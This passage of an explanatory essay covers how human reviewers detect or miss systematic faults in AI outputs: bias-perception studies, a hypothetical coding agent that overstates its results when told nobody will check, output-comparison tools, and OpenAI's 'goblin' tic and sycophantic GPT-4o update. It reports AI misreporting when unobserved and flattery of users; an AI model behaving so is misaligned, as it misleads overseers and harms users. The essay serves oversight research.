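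In the first study, with 247 participants, the company denied a rise to half of the women who deserved one and gave a rise to half of the men who did not deserve one. None of its unjust decisions favoured women or disadvantaged men. Participants' sensitivity (d-prime) was 1.66 and their criterion was 0.15, which corresponds to flagging about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones.

Participants were more likely to flag a denied rise than a granted one, whether or not the decision was just. They were also more likely to flag denials to women and rises for men, which fit the stereotype of sex discrimination. To test whether this stereotype also helped people recognise unjust decisions, Jakob and colleagues gave 487 participants decisions in which errors were equally common for women and men. People still flagged the stereotypical cases more readily (a change in criterion) but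 were no better at telling just from unjust decisions among them (no change in sensitivity).

These sensitivity figures measure how well people recognise unjust decisions one at a time. The ratings they gave afterwards show more clearly how well they noticed the overall pattern. The scale ran from 0 (bias against men) to 4 (bias against women), with 2 for no bias. The average was 3.01 when the company favoured men and 1.62 when it favoured women to the same extent. People noticed both patterns, but they rated the expected bias, against women, more than twice as far from neutral as the unexpected bias against men. When there was no gender bias, the average was 2.24.

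In a further study, 240 people judged whether a company had placed trainees in the right one of two equally respected departments. All 32 wrongly placed women had been put in one department, and all 32 wrongly placed men in the other. Participants recognised individual errors well (sensitivity 2.18) but hardly noticed the link with gender. When asked how often each kind of error occurred, they rated the kinds that did occur only 0.16 standard deviations higher than the kinds that never did. The difference was 1.21 standard deviations for pay rises, where the errors had the same structure but fitted a stereotype.

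Jakob and colleagues conclude that people need a stereotype to direct their attention to a pattern before they can learn it. The instructions may also have mattered, because they described the pay decisions as possibly biased and the placements only as possibly erroneous. Under either explanation, a reviewer of AI models can be good at finding faulty transcripts and still not notice what they have in common, if nobody has suggested what it might be.

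### Training images that tied race to emotion

People can also overlook a perfect correlation when they see the cases together. Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and Eunchae Jang tested this in three online experiments with 769 participants, reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). They built 12 versions of a prototype AI system that classifies facial expressions, showed participants examples of its supposed training images, and asked whether the system treated every racial group equally.

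Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the conditions. In the first experiment, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black, or at least mostly so. A system trained on such images could learn to use race as a sign of emotion. In the second experiment, some participants saw only white faces in both categories, so the system would have had no chance to learn from anyone else. The third experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of images:

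- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- only white faces
- only Black faces
- faces in which race and emotion were unrelated.

Most participants in all three experiments reported no bias. Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion even when it was "staring them in the face".

A weak signal cannot explain this. In at least one condition, every unhappy face was Black. If all the happy faces were white as well, the contingency difference (delta P) would be 1, the highest possible value, and a few images would be enough to reveal it. If five white and five Black faces were randomly split into five happy and five unhappy ones, the split would separate the races perfectly less than one time in a hundred. The participants did not need to remember earlier cases or estimate a small difference between two rates.

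But participants who reported no bias may still have seen the pattern. The question was about how the system treated people, so a participant could have noticed that all the sad faces were Black without realising that this would affect the system. Sundar says that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't". Answers to the published question don't show which participants overlooked the pattern and which saw it and thought it harmless. A further question about what the faces in each group, happy or sad, had in common would have helped.

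Black participants were more likely than white participants to report bias, often doing so only when the unhappy faces were Black. They may have looked more carefully at how the images portrayed their own group, or been readier to suspect bias. The experiments did not measure sensitivity and criterion separately, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Either way, the result is a reason to include people from groups the model might harm among its reviewers.

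The system's performance changed most people's minds. In some versions, the system classified white people's expressions well but made mistakes with Black people's. Participants who saw this were much more inclined to call it biased, and Chen says they then ignored the training images altogether. Errors are a good reason to suspect bias, but relying on them alone is risky, because a few correct classifications could reassure people about a system whose training data would make it fail later. The experiments do not establish that good performance reassures people, only that visibly biased performance persuades them.

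### When the total misleads

Crosby's experiments favour putting cases together, but a total can hide a pattern or even reverse it. In the invented example of the coding agent, suppose that most of the tasks with the notice that nobody would check the work were hard:

| | Overstatements with the notice | Overstatements without the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 23 of 300 (7.7%) | 10 of 100 (10.0%) |
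| Easy tasks | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 8 of 500 (1.6%) |
| All tasks | 24 of 400 (6.0%) | 18 of 600 (3.0%) |

The agent overstates more often overall when the notice is present, but less often when hard and easy tasks are considered separately. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises here because the agent overstates more often on hard tasks, which make up 75% of the transcripts with the notice and 17% of those without it. Similarly, women had a lower overall admission rate than men to graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

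A reviewer can correct for the imbalance by weighting both groups to the same mix of tasks. Hard tasks make up 40% of the 1,000 transcripts. With that mix, the rate would be 3.7% with the notice (0.4 × 7.7 + 0.6 × 1.0) and 5.0% without it (0.4 × 10.0 + 0.6 × 1.6). Chance could easily produce the remaining difference, so these transcripts would be no evidence that the notice changes the agent's honesty.

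This does not undermine Crosby's result. The company in her study discriminated in the same direction in every department, and her large table listed the departments together without merging them into one total. A reviewer who sees the rates for hard and easy tasks side by side can compare them and still notice when the total is misleading.

Dividing cases into groups can also hide real unfairness. Ferree and McQuillan point out that salary studies usually compare women with men of the same academic rank. If a university unfairly promotes fewer women, many women will have normal pay for a rank that is too low, and the comparison will miss part of the discrimination. Leaving rank out can make discrimination look greater than it is, since women may hold lower ranks simply because more of them started recently.

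The equivalent mistake with the coding agent would be to compare only transcripts in which it ran the same number of tests. If the notice leads the agent to skip tests, and skipping tests leads it to overstate its results, this comparison would remove the effect the reviewer is looking for. Task difficulty is safer to adjust for because it was fixed before the agent saw the notice.

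## Can people tell two sets of model outputs apart?

In the experiments on pay and hiring, people knew roughly what to look for, but a reviewer checking a new version of a model often doesn't. The developer has changed the model or its instructions, and the reviewer has to find out what else changed as a result. Any two outputs will differ partly by chance, so the reviewer has to compare a set of old outputs with a set of new ones to find the systematic differences.

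Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who compare sets of model outputs in their work. The interviewees often sampled five to ten outputs to get a sense of a model's behaviour, and found longer lists overwhelming. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in search of rare behaviour.

### Ten texts in each group

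In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice a difference without being told what to look for. They recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and excluded three for failing quality checks. Most of the other 47 had never programmed. Each person read two groups of ten texts, with about 30 words per text, and described any general differences between the groups. The researchers told them there might be none, one or several. In a pilot study, ten texts per group was the most that people could read carefully.

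Everyone did two of these tasks. In one, the texts described a doctor, called Dr. Smith in one group and Dr. Li in the other, and the difference to find was the doctors' gender. In the other, the texts described an American harvest, and the only systematic difference was that the researchers had changed the crops in one group to maize and beans. In one of the two tasks, each person also saw a hint that said which group used certain words more often. The words were "her" for the doctors and "maize, beans" for the harvest.

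Without the hint, fewer than 60% of people found the gender difference and only 25% found the difference in crops. The hint raised both rates significantly (p < 0.05 for gender and p < 0.01 for crops). With about 23 people in each condition, those p-values imply that at least about 80% of people given the hint found the gender difference and 60% found the crop difference. People also worked faster with the hint, taking an average of 207 seconds instead of 301 on the harvest task. They found the tasks easier but were not significantly more confident in their answers.

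The hint made the tasks much simpler than a real comparison would be. It named the one difference the researchers had in mind, so someone who copied "maize" and "beans" into the answer box would have been right. Real comparisons produce many distinguishing words, and the reviewer has to decide which matter. *Human-Centric Methods in NLP* (Hedderich, 2025), a set of slides by the lead author, calls the user study "very simplistic".

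People also reported differences that were not systematic. In the harvest task, 54% of those without the hint cited differences in things such as hard work, machinery and the size of the farm. The hint reduced this only to 43%. Many of these people may have described the 20 texts correctly, but it is a mistake to expect such differences to persist in the next 20, because they often arise by chance. If half of all harvest texts mention machinery, two random groups of ten will differ by three or more mentions about a quarter of the time. With five unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one differs by that much is 78%.

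### Finding the distinguishing words

The hints came from Spotlight, a method Hedderich's group developed for comparing sets of outputs. It treats each text as a set of tokens, here words and punctuation marks. A pattern is one or more tokens that occur in the same text, such as "Dear" and "Professor". Spotlight looks for patterns that are systematically more common in one set of outputs than in the other.

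A program called Premise does the search. Hedderich explains that it relies on lossless compression: a good set of patterns is one that allows the shortest exact description of the data. Premise looks for the patterns M that minimise

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the patterns and L(D | M) is the number needed to reproduce the data D with their help. With no patterns, the data take too many bits. With a separate pattern for every accident in the data, the patterns themselves take too many.

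A simplified calculation shows how this filters out noise. Suppose "he" appears in 5 of 10 texts in one group and 8 of 10 in the other. Recording which texts contain the word takes 18.7 bits if both groups share one rate and 17.2 bits if each has its own. Separate rates save 1.5 bits, but picking the word out of a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the pattern isn't worth stating. With the same shares in groups of 100, separate rates save about 15 bits, which is enough to justify stating it. Premise uses a more elaborate code, but it also needs more texts to accept a weaker difference.

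By comparing hundreds of texts, the method found changes that someone reading only ten might overlook or dismiss. When Hedderich and colleagues had Llama 2 write 500 stories about a doctor, most of the doctors were women. When they added the name Smith, 499 of 500 were men. Oatmeal breakfasts appeared in none of GPT-3.5's stories about a Dr. Li, but in 305 of 500 by GPT-4o-mini. A rarer fault appeared when the researchers told Llama 2 to answer questions as an agreeable person. In 41 of 500 answers, it told readers what they themselves believed instead of giving the agreeable person's opinion. Someone who read ten of those answers would have had a more than 40% chance of seeing no examples of this fault.

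### How much evidence ten texts contain

Hedderich and colleagues tested Premise and its competitors on sets of texts with a known difference. They took stories that Llama 2 had generated about male doctors and changed the pronouns in some, so that 50% of the doctors in one group and 80% in the other were men. A method succeeded if it identified any gendered pronoun as a difference.

| Method | 10 texts per group | 50 | 100 | 200 |
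|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word scores (c-tf-idf) | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Premise | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| PySubgroup | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| GPT-4o, full stories | Found | Could not run | Could not run | Could not run |
| GPT-4o, first two sentences | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full stories | Found | Missed | Could not run | Could not run |
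| Llama 3.1 70B, first two sentences | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full stories | Missed | Missed | Missed | Could not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first two sentences | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |

PySubgroup, like Premise, is a data-mining program. Two others, Cortana and SPuManTE, never found the difference.

In groups of ten, the difference amounts to 5 male doctors against 8. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.35, so no one could settle the matter from ten texts per group. The texts do contain some evidence. An ideal observer who knew that only gender might differ, and had to decide whether the true shares were 50% and 80% or 65% in both groups, would be right about 76% of the time. A standard test needs about 36 texts per group to detect the difference four times out of five. Premise and PySubgroup missed the difference with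 10 texts and found it with 50, so they did about as well as the evidence allows.

Word scores (c-tf-idf) and GPT-4o both returned a pronoun with only ten texts per group, but this doesn't show that they are more sensitive. C-tf-idf ranks words by how typical they are of one group and returns the top of the list, without testing whether the ranking could be due to chance. In another test, on emails to professors, the first words it returned were "to", "you", "and" and "your", and a method that returns common words so readily will sometimes return the right one. The benchmark had no control comparison in which both groups had the same share of men, so it can't show whether the methods are more sensitive or just report differences more readily.

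The same problem affects the weakest bias in the benchmark, where the doctor is male in 50% of one group's texts and 60% of the other's, with 100 texts per group. Word scores, PySubgroup, GPT-4o and the larger Llama model all found this bias, and Premise did not. But the difference gives a p-value of about 0.2, so a careful statistician would have missed it too. Reliable detection would take nearly 400 texts per group.

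The language models' other failures are harder to excuse. Full stories soon exceeded the available memory or the input limit. Cutting each story to its first two sentences made room for more stories, but GPT-4o then found the difference with 100 texts per group and missed it with 150 and 200, whereas an ideal observer would improve with more evidence. The models may have been unable to count accurately across hundreds of stories. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so their results do not show what current models can do, especially if a model is allowed to write a program to do the counting.

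Knowing which feature to compare also matters. Suppose maize or beans appear in five of ten harvest texts in one group and in none of the ten in the other. Someone who had decided in advance to compare crops would get a p-value of 0.03. Someone who considered 100 features, and corrected for that, would need nine of ten against none for a significant result. Some of the people who overlooked the crops may therefore have had too little evidence to single them out, even though the difference is plain to anyone who knows about it.

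Algorithms also had trouble with long phrases and rare words. In the test with emails, Premise was the only method to find any of the planted phrases exactly. When partial matches also counted, about 90% of the patterns it reported were right, and it found about 70% of the planted ones. In a test with 5,000 film reviews per group, the methods found changes to common words far more often than changes to rare ones.

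Word patterns would also be a poor way to detect the overstatement in the coding example. An honest agent and a dishonest one can both write "all tests pass", and comparing the words in their final messages would not reveal whether the tests did pass.

### A graph or a list

A display can help people compare outputs without deciding for them which words matter. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, which draws many outputs as one graph. The software splits each output into words and links them in order, then merges words from different outputs if they are the same or similar in meaning. It is less likely to merge words that appear at different positions in their sentences. Each output becomes a path through the graph, and words shared by more outputs appear larger. If a model is asked for a fictional character and often uses the name Elara, many paths run through one large "Elara" and then separate.

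The researchers compared the graph with a plain list of the same outputs in three online studies. Participants acted as game designers comparing descriptions of monsters and places, and everyone used both displays.

- For the diversity task, people saw two sets of outputs from the same prompt and judged which was more varied. The sets differed by 0.1 in temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.
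- In the description task, they answered questions about 20 outputs from one prompt, such as which name appeared most often.
- The comparison task involved 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts. People judged, for example, which prompt mentioned a creature more often or which one had produced a given sentence.

| Task | Participants | Included in analysis | Accuracy with graph minus accuracy with list | 95% confidence interval |
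|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 47 | 36 | +12 points | +3 to +21 |
| Description | 44 | 26 | −6 points | −10 to −2 |
| Comparison | 40 | 40 | −10 points | −16 to −4 |

The graph helped people judge diversity because they could see it in the graph's shape without reading the sentences. Similar outputs share most of their path, while varied ones spread out. With a list, people have to remember earlier outputs while they read later ones, and one participant complained of having to "remember what you read 20 lines ago".

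The other two tasks mostly asked about details. People need to read whole sentences to decide which prompt produced one, but the graph breaks sentences into fragments and overlaps them with others. The list was better for estimating percentages and for comparing how often names and phrases appeared. This is a little surprising because the graph shows a word's frequency by its size, but participants found the graph crowded and hard to follow.

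For the description and comparison tasks, Reif and colleagues worked out the correct answers from the outputs on the screen. Participants had all the evidence in front of them, so their errors came from how they used it. A table of word counts would have answered many of the questions, but neither display included one. In the diversity task, however, the correct answer was the set generated at the higher temperature. The lower-temperature set can turn out more varied by chance, so even an ideal observer would make some mistakes.

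In all three studies, participants preferred the graph for understanding the range and distribution of outputs, even though they answered more accurately with the list in two of them. About 80% liked the idea of combining the two displays. GROVE combines them, but the studies tested each display only on its own.

Exclusions weaken the first two results. The analysis left out 11 people in the diversity study and 18 in the description study who ran out of time with one of the displays. The results therefore apply to people who finished in time, who may also have found the displays easiest. The comparison study excluded nobody, and its task is the closest of the three to a reviewer's.

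The outputs were all short and similar in structure. Reif and colleagues found that long or highly varied outputs make the graph unreadable, and that adding more of them can make it worse. Agent transcripts are long and varied, so a graph of their words would probably fail, although a map of the agents' actions might work.

Other displays have had less testing. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes heatmaps in which each column is one output, each row is a topic, style or type of formatting, and the colour shows how strongly it is present. In one of the paper's four examples, a small Llama model answered three versions of a philosophy question, which differed in politeness, 100 times each. The heatmaps showed refusals after the rude version, which the researchers expected from earlier work, and also after the neutral one.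 The examples show that researchers who know the data can see such patterns, but they do not measure how often other people would notice them, or how often anyone would mistake noise for a pattern.

### Confident reviewers who missed the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) suggests that reviewers don't know when they are likely to be wrong. If they did, they could partly make up for the patterns they miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. They warned participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. One silent defect was a program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill.

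Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

These people had not stopped checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic checks | 65 |
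| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People also fixed two further defects without testing for them specifically, and one of these people just read the code. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. Testing a refund equal to the original charge would have exposed the billing error at once, but people had to think of that test.

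The time people spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A company deciding which transcripts need a second reader should therefore not rely on the first reader's confidence. Time spent is an imperfect substitute, since finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

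The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their results for the first set. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, a far higher rate than most transcript reviewers would encounter.

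People could find each of these defects within a single task, so the study did not test whether they notice patterns across cases. It does show that people can overlook decisive evidence, or fail to look for it, without feeling any less certain.

### No test on long transcripts

No one appears to have published an experiment that planted misbehaviour at known rates in long agent transcripts and tested whether trained reviewers noticed the pattern. Hedderich and colleagues planted a difference between groups, but used 30-word texts and untrained readers. Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in an agent's work, but asked people to find them one at a time. Estimates of how well reviewers would do with real transcripts are therefore still extrapolations.

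Such an experiment would take a lot of reading. Even if an agent overstated its results in 10% of one group of transcripts and 50% of the other, a reviewer would need about 17 transcripts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. At an hour per transcript, one comparison would take one reviewer 34 hours. The researchers would also need control comparisons between groups with equal rates, to find out how often reviewers report a difference that isn't there. If reviewers labelled each transcript before comparing the groups, the researchers could tell whether those who missed a difference had failed to recognise the overstatements or had recognised them but not noticed that one group contained more.

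## Creature words and flattery in ChatGPT

AI companies sometimes publish accounts of how their staff noticed or missed a fault in a model, and these accounts partly make up for the lack of experiments. OpenAI has published two about ChatGPT. In one, a researcher suspected that the model was overusing two words, and a count confirmed it. In the other, expert testers felt that something was wrong with a new version, but OpenAI released it because its measurements looked good.

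### A few goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company then started to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

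The researcher could not have established this by reading responses. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), identifying a tic takes repeated observations in comparable contexts and a baseline of similar writing. At the usual 80% power, detecting a 175% rise in a rare word takes enough responses to contain about 10 mentions before the launch and 26 after it. If "goblin" had originally appeared in one response in 10,000, that would mean about 96,000 responses from each period. Detecting a 52% rise takes about 73 mentions before the launch and 111 after it. Seeing a few mentions of goblins was a good reason to ask for a count, but very little evidence of a trend.

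OpenAI decided the increase was not especially alarming. Using the word "goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, and a rare word can still be rare after a large percentage rise. OpenAI has not published the underlying rates, so outsiders cannot tell how rare the word was. Comparing usage before and after a launch also can't separate a change in the model from a change in what users ask about.

### Tracing the habit to one personality

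A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. Some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered.

| Setting | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions per response, relative to the average |
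|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| All others | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 |

Mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with the Nerdy personality as elsewhere (26.7 divided by 0.34). This may be why some users saw goblins constantly and others hardly at all. The ratio does not give the contingency difference (delta P), which also depends on the unpublished overall rate.

If there were one goblin mention per 1,000 responses overall, the rate would be about 27 per 1,000 with the Nerdy personality and one per 2,900 in all other responses. Someone who read 100 random responses would probably see no goblins, but could expect two or three in 100 Nerdy responses. A breakdown by personality might have pointed to the cause in November, although OpenAI has published how concentrated the mentions were in Nerdy responses only for the later analysis.

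OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. But the concentration did not prove that training was responsible, because the Nerdy personality's instructions asked for "playful use of language", which could also have explained it. The company therefore looked at how it had rewarded the model. In reinforcement learning, a model's responses to a task are scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same matters because some requests, such as one for a fantasy story, might lead to both goblins and high scores.

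The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21 (16 of 21). If creature words had no effect on the scores, they would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage from more datasets would be stronger evidence. But OpenAI reported this signal because it stood out from the rest, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely than 1.3%. The percentage also doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

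OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions. During training, mentions of creatures without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the others. It also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded responses contained creature words, the model produced more of them, and the company used some of the model's responses as examples in later training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) has since used the habit to test how such behaviour spreads, with 10,000 ordinary requests and a small model told to mention a goblin in every answer.

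A search of the training examples for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Telling tics from legitimate mentions requires checking whether the animal has anything to do with the question, which a word count alone cannot do.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. The Nerdy personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions, so withdrawing it would have cut the total by about that much even if the model behaved the same elsewhere. The drop that followed was therefore not evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.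 Employees who tried it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

### The update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered its users. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and it includes more than compliments. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

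The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version then went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
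| Safety evaluations | Mainly harmful requests, and topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users liked the new version |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model, informally called "vibe checks" | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

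OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, the testers had named a specific behaviour that somebody could have counted.

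OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained about absurd praise. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

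The previous version, from late March, was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. If each version flatters a little more than the last, and reviewers compare it only with the one before, every comparison may look acceptable while the total change becomes large. Reviewers would need a fixed standard, or a much older version, to notice the change.

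OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's personality block a release even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle updates.

### A test of approval

The conversations contained evidence of flattery, but the A/B test measured approval. Adding participants would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the new version without solving the problem.

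Counting flattering replies in a modest sample might have revealed the change. If their share had doubled from 20% to 40%, for example, labelling about 80 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting it. People can recognise strong flattery when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be very flattering 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots designed not to be. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a random rating of a flattering chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a non-flattering one about 95% of the time. Smaller shifts would be harder to see.

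Later evidence confirms that users can give higher ratings to potentially harmful conversations. Anthropic looked for conversations in which its model Claude could have distorted users' beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a false theory. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than the rest. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgements or drafts, which they often regretted. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

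But people do not always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, some with advice from a chatbot. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as they like. Because more flattery can either raise or lower approval, a company that wants to know how much its chatbot flatters people has to measure flattery separately.

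### Measuring flattery since 2025

The *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, gave OpenAI's first measurements of flattery in live ChatGPT traffic. In a random sample of responses from early user tests, flattery was 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so the reduction could have been from 40% to about 12% or from 4% to about 1%. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the two scores are similar, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what the grader penalises.

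Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) does give absolute rates. In a random sample of a million conversations, researchers identified about 38,000 in which people wanted personal advice, and an automatic grader found flattery in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations but about a third of the flattering ones, so flattery was nearly four times as common there as in other advice. Flattery was much less concentrated than the goblins were, but the overall figure of 9% still does not show where it was most common. Flattery was also twice as common when users pushed back (18% against 9%). Staff checked only a small subset of the grader's verdicts by hand.

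Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time. Their main measures came from language models, but human ratings agreed well with them. Because the study tested only first replies, it cannot show how models respond to pushback. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes tests that can, such as SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure.

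Outsiders also cannot be sure that a model stays the same between tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT's models respond over long conversations, found that the same API endpoint gave opposite results two months apart.

OpenAI now also tries to forecast misbehaviour before a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. These forecasts now appear in system cards such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000.

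The method could in principle have measured both mentions of goblins and flattery, but only if somebody had decided to count them. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours, which did not include flattery as such but did include encouraging users to depend on the chatbot emotionally. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was a slight fall in this behaviour, from 12.6 to 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 32.1. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another OpenAI method, in which AI judges examine users' reactions to find unknown faults.

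### How far to trust a hunch

A hunch about the goblins led to a count, whereas a hunch about GPT-4o was set aside because of counts of other things. Lambert (2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*) thinks researchers are so used to trusting what they can measure that they neglect what they haven't measured. Lambert quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right."

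Anthropic's experience seems to support this. In early March 2026, it began investigating complaints that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems. It eventually found three causes. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of testing before broader tests showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar course of events after complaints in August 2025.

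But "normal variation" means that some users complain even when nothing has changed. Companies publish post-mortems to explain faults, and have little reason to write about a tester who felt uneasy about a good model. The published cases therefore include some of the hits and almost none of the false alarms, and nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity from hits alone.

Suppose one release in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and testers sense something wrong in 80% of those. If they also feel uneasy about 5% of sound releases, 46% of their hunches will be right. If they feel uneasy about half of the sound releases, only 8% will be right. The GPT-4o case could have occurred at either rate of false alarms.

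A social media post suggested that GPT-5.5 would answer "goblin" when asked for a creature beginning with G. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" in all ten tries, whereas the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times out of ten. These results don't support the post's claim, though ten tries can't rule out a "goblin" rate as high as about 26%. The question also reveals little about the model's metaphors in ordinary answers.

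Medical researchers have recorded both doctors' hunches and how many were false alarms. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, the probability of cancer or another serious disease rose from 8.4% to 18.4% when a family doctor felt alarmed, so more than four out of five alarms were false. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* cites a study in which acting on gut feeling could have caught two of six serious childhood infections that doctors missed, but with 44 false alarms. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, alarm alone did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection. AI testers may do better or worse than doctors, but these results show that hunches can be informative even if most of them are wrong.

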